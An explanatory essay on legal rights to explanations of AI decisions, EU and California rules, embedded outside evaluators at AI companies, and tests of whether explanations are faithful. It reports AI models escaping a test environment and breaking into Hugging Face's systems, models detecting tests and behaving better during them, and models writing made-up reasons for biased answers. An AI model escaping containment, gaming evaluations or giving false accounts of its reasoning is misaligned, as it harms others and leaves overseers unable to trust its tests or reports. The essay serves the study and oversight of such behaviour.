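In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can ask about an automated decision (Case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court suggested telling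 the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The court's suggestion takes little computation. If a credit model uses 20 facts about each applicant, trying five other values for each fact takes 100 runs, and trying every combination of those values for each pair of facts takes another 4,750. Finding the smallest change that would alter the answer is NP-complete for neural networks, but the court's suggestion doesn't require it.

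Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by changing the input as described and running the model again. But the explanation leaves out what the model inferred. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that another 200 euros of monthly income would have been enough for approval, while the model was using the applicant's address to guess their ethnicity. To find that out, someone would have to examine the model's activations or test it on many applications that differ only in the address.

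Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar right. People can demand an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer that rents a model from another company can vary the inputs, but it may not have access to the activations, which it would need to fit a probe.

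In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Hiring and credit systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

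Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and Orrick doesn't list it among the changes. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says the delay covers the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. Since Article 86 covers only decisions based on such systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

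### Known hazards and tests

Once the postponed duties apply, developers of high-risk systems must document the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. They must also warn deployers about known risks and make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A developer can describe a network's design, data and error rates without understanding any of its learned subroutines. Technical standards will largely determine how much interpretation is enough, and Orrick names difficulties with these standards as one reason for the delay.

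Since August 2025, separate rules have covered general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

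California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

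Duties like these require little computation beyond the tests themselves. Their weakness is that a company has to disclose only what it knows, which gives it a reason not to investigate. Anthropic could truthfully have reported only the reassuring result of its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, without ever suppressing the model's awareness of being tested to see how its behavior changed. A disclosure rule could reasonably require a company to say whether it ran such a check and what it found, without requiring it to explain the rest of the model.

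### What outside assessors can see

European law already provides for some access to models. An outside body that has to certify a high-risk system will be able to demand the trained model, including its relevant parameters, if other ways of checking have failed. The European Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's rules. The auditor can establish whether a company followed its own safety plan without examining the model's activations.

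The AI companies' voluntary arrangements go further. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets METR see the evidence and publish conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table shows what each team may examine.

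| Team | Company | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors have, including a view of training |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training runs |
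| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and past transcripts |

An assessor who can only sample from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, sees the model's outputs but not its activations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from OpenAI under which only Goodfire has an explicit brief to analyse model internals. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

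The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, by default, details of its models' architecture from outside assessors. Anthropic says the architectural details could leak, because assessors also work with other companies, and that they rarely matter for judging risk. It will share them when they do matter. An assessor could use a probe or an activation decoder with access only to the activations, but could not produce a mechanistic estimate, which ARC wants to derive from the weights, without knowing the architecture. If methods like ARC's ever work on large models, assessors will need the architectural details that Anthropic now withholds by default.

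Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, prevents the team from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the teams seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak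 to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Assessors can reach useful conclusions without a full account. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed with Anthropic in an earlier review that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR could make this important correction without reverse-engineering the models.

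### When a duty should begin

California's published reports are due by the time a model is released, and the EU's duties on high-risk systems apply when a system reaches the market. If ARC is right that some structure can be found only by following training, an explainer that starts at release starts too late to find it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply earlier, since developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. That notice could also trigger a duty to keep records.

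Keeping records needn't be expensive. For the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights, one checkpoint at two bytes per weight takes 20 gigabytes, and a thousand take 20 terabytes. With the optimiser's running averages, which training also needs, the total might be 160 terabytes. If the developer also keeps the random seeds and the order of the training data, an explainer could replay any stretch of training later. Small rounding differences between chips can make a replay diverge from the original, so the developer would have to plan for this from the start. Replaying all of training would take 6 × 10^22 operations on top of the computation for the explanation. The records would therefore preserve the chance to explain the model later, though at a large cost and after a delay, possibly of months. This makes a duty to keep them reasonable even while nobody knows whether ARC's method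 will work.

Release is also too late for reasons unrelated to ARC. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and couldn't query the model involved. They want assessors to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for assessing models by date rather than at release. Four companies gave METR access to the most capable internal models they had at the time.

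### Who should pay

Assessors who depend on a company for money have a reason to please it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at a billion dollars or more from each company over five years. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computation, devices and office space.

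Transluce's arrangement suggests a sensible division of responsibility for assessments. The developer already owns the chips and the model, so it can supply the computation without controlling the assessors' conclusions. The assessors' salaries could come from a fund to which all large developers contribute in proportion to the computation they use for training. The EU's AI Office can now reclaim its costs from companies, but according to Orrick only where it has established a breach, so the public pays for every inspection that finds nothing wrong.

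A full account would cost much more. Suppose that explaining a model takes as much computation as training it, and that training took 10^26 operations, California's threshold. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, the explanation would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost 140 million dollars at two dollars an hour. A company with 500 million dollars in revenue, the smallest to which California's main duties apply, would have to spend more than a quarter of that revenue explaining a single model.

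### Should deployment depend on interpretability?

Some people would forbid companies to deploy a model that nobody can explain. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin suggested a more moderate rule, that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. That is reasonable for credit scoring, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. It would hardly restrict the most capable language models, because no interpretable model built so far can match them.

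A stricter rule would apply even where no readable alternative exists. The case for it is that behavioural tests lose much of their value once a model can recognise them. A company's model might pass every test without the company knowing why it behaves well. The rule would also keep careful companies from being put at a disadvantage, because their rivals would have to spend on extraction too.

Opponents answer that no good standard exists. A rule that demanded a full account would ban every capable model, since ARC can't yet fully explain even a network with 432 weights. If the rule only demanded an explanation that officials found convincing, companies could satisfy it with well-written text. Geoffrey Hinton told *Wired* in 2018 that requiring AI systems to explain themselves would be "a complete disaster". He said that people can't explain how they do most things either, and that asking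 them to forces them to make up a story.

Language models can also make up reasons for their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. Today's models are very different, but an official who judges explanations by how well they read would still have no protection against made-up ones.

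Supporters of a strict rule can accept that it would ban some systems, since its purpose is to stop models that nobody understands. They could limit it to the most dangerous uses, such as running a power grid without supervision. Opponents can reply that regulators approve medicines based on trials, sometimes without knowing how the medicines work, as with lithium. But this comparison doesn't help much with models that can detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test, since medicines can't do this.

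A regulator could require companies to answer a short list of questions before deployment, such as whether the model recognises tests and how it behaves when researchers suppress that recognition. Answering these two for Sonnet 4.5 took little computation beyond repeating the tests. The list would miss any danger that nobody had thought of. Some questions also can't be answered with current tools, and the rule would have to cover that case, because otherwise companies would have a strong incentive to give a confident answer anyway. The rule might allow such a model to answer users' questions but not to act without supervision.

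### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it states what produced that output. Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but judging whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model.

One way to test a company's extraction tool is to secretly train a copy of the model to rely on a specific fact, such as the applicant's postcode, and check whether the tool reports it. If the tool found all 59 facts planted this way, an assessor could be about 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 95 per cent of facts of that kind. Training 59 copies of the 10-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens each would take about 3.5 × 10^19 operations, or 0.06 per cent of the original training. Agents with the natural language autoencoder rarely found the motive that Anthropic had planted in Claude Haiku 3.5, so current tools would probably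 do badly. A rule could start without a pass mark and require companies to publish the tool's success rate next to its explanations, as makers of medical tests publish how many cases their tests miss.

Assessors should also check that the explanation depends on the model at all. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers. Some popular explanation methods still produced nearly the same pictures, so those pictures can't have revealed much about what the networks had learned. For tools that explain in words, the equivalent check is the comparison with a reader that sees only the input text.

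Planted facts may be easier to find than those a model picks up in ordinary training, because the assessor adds them all at once and in a similar way. A company could also train its tool to recognise planted facts, and the tool would pass the test while missing everything else. Assessors would have to keep changing how they plant the facts, and include some that the model learns gradually from the start of training.
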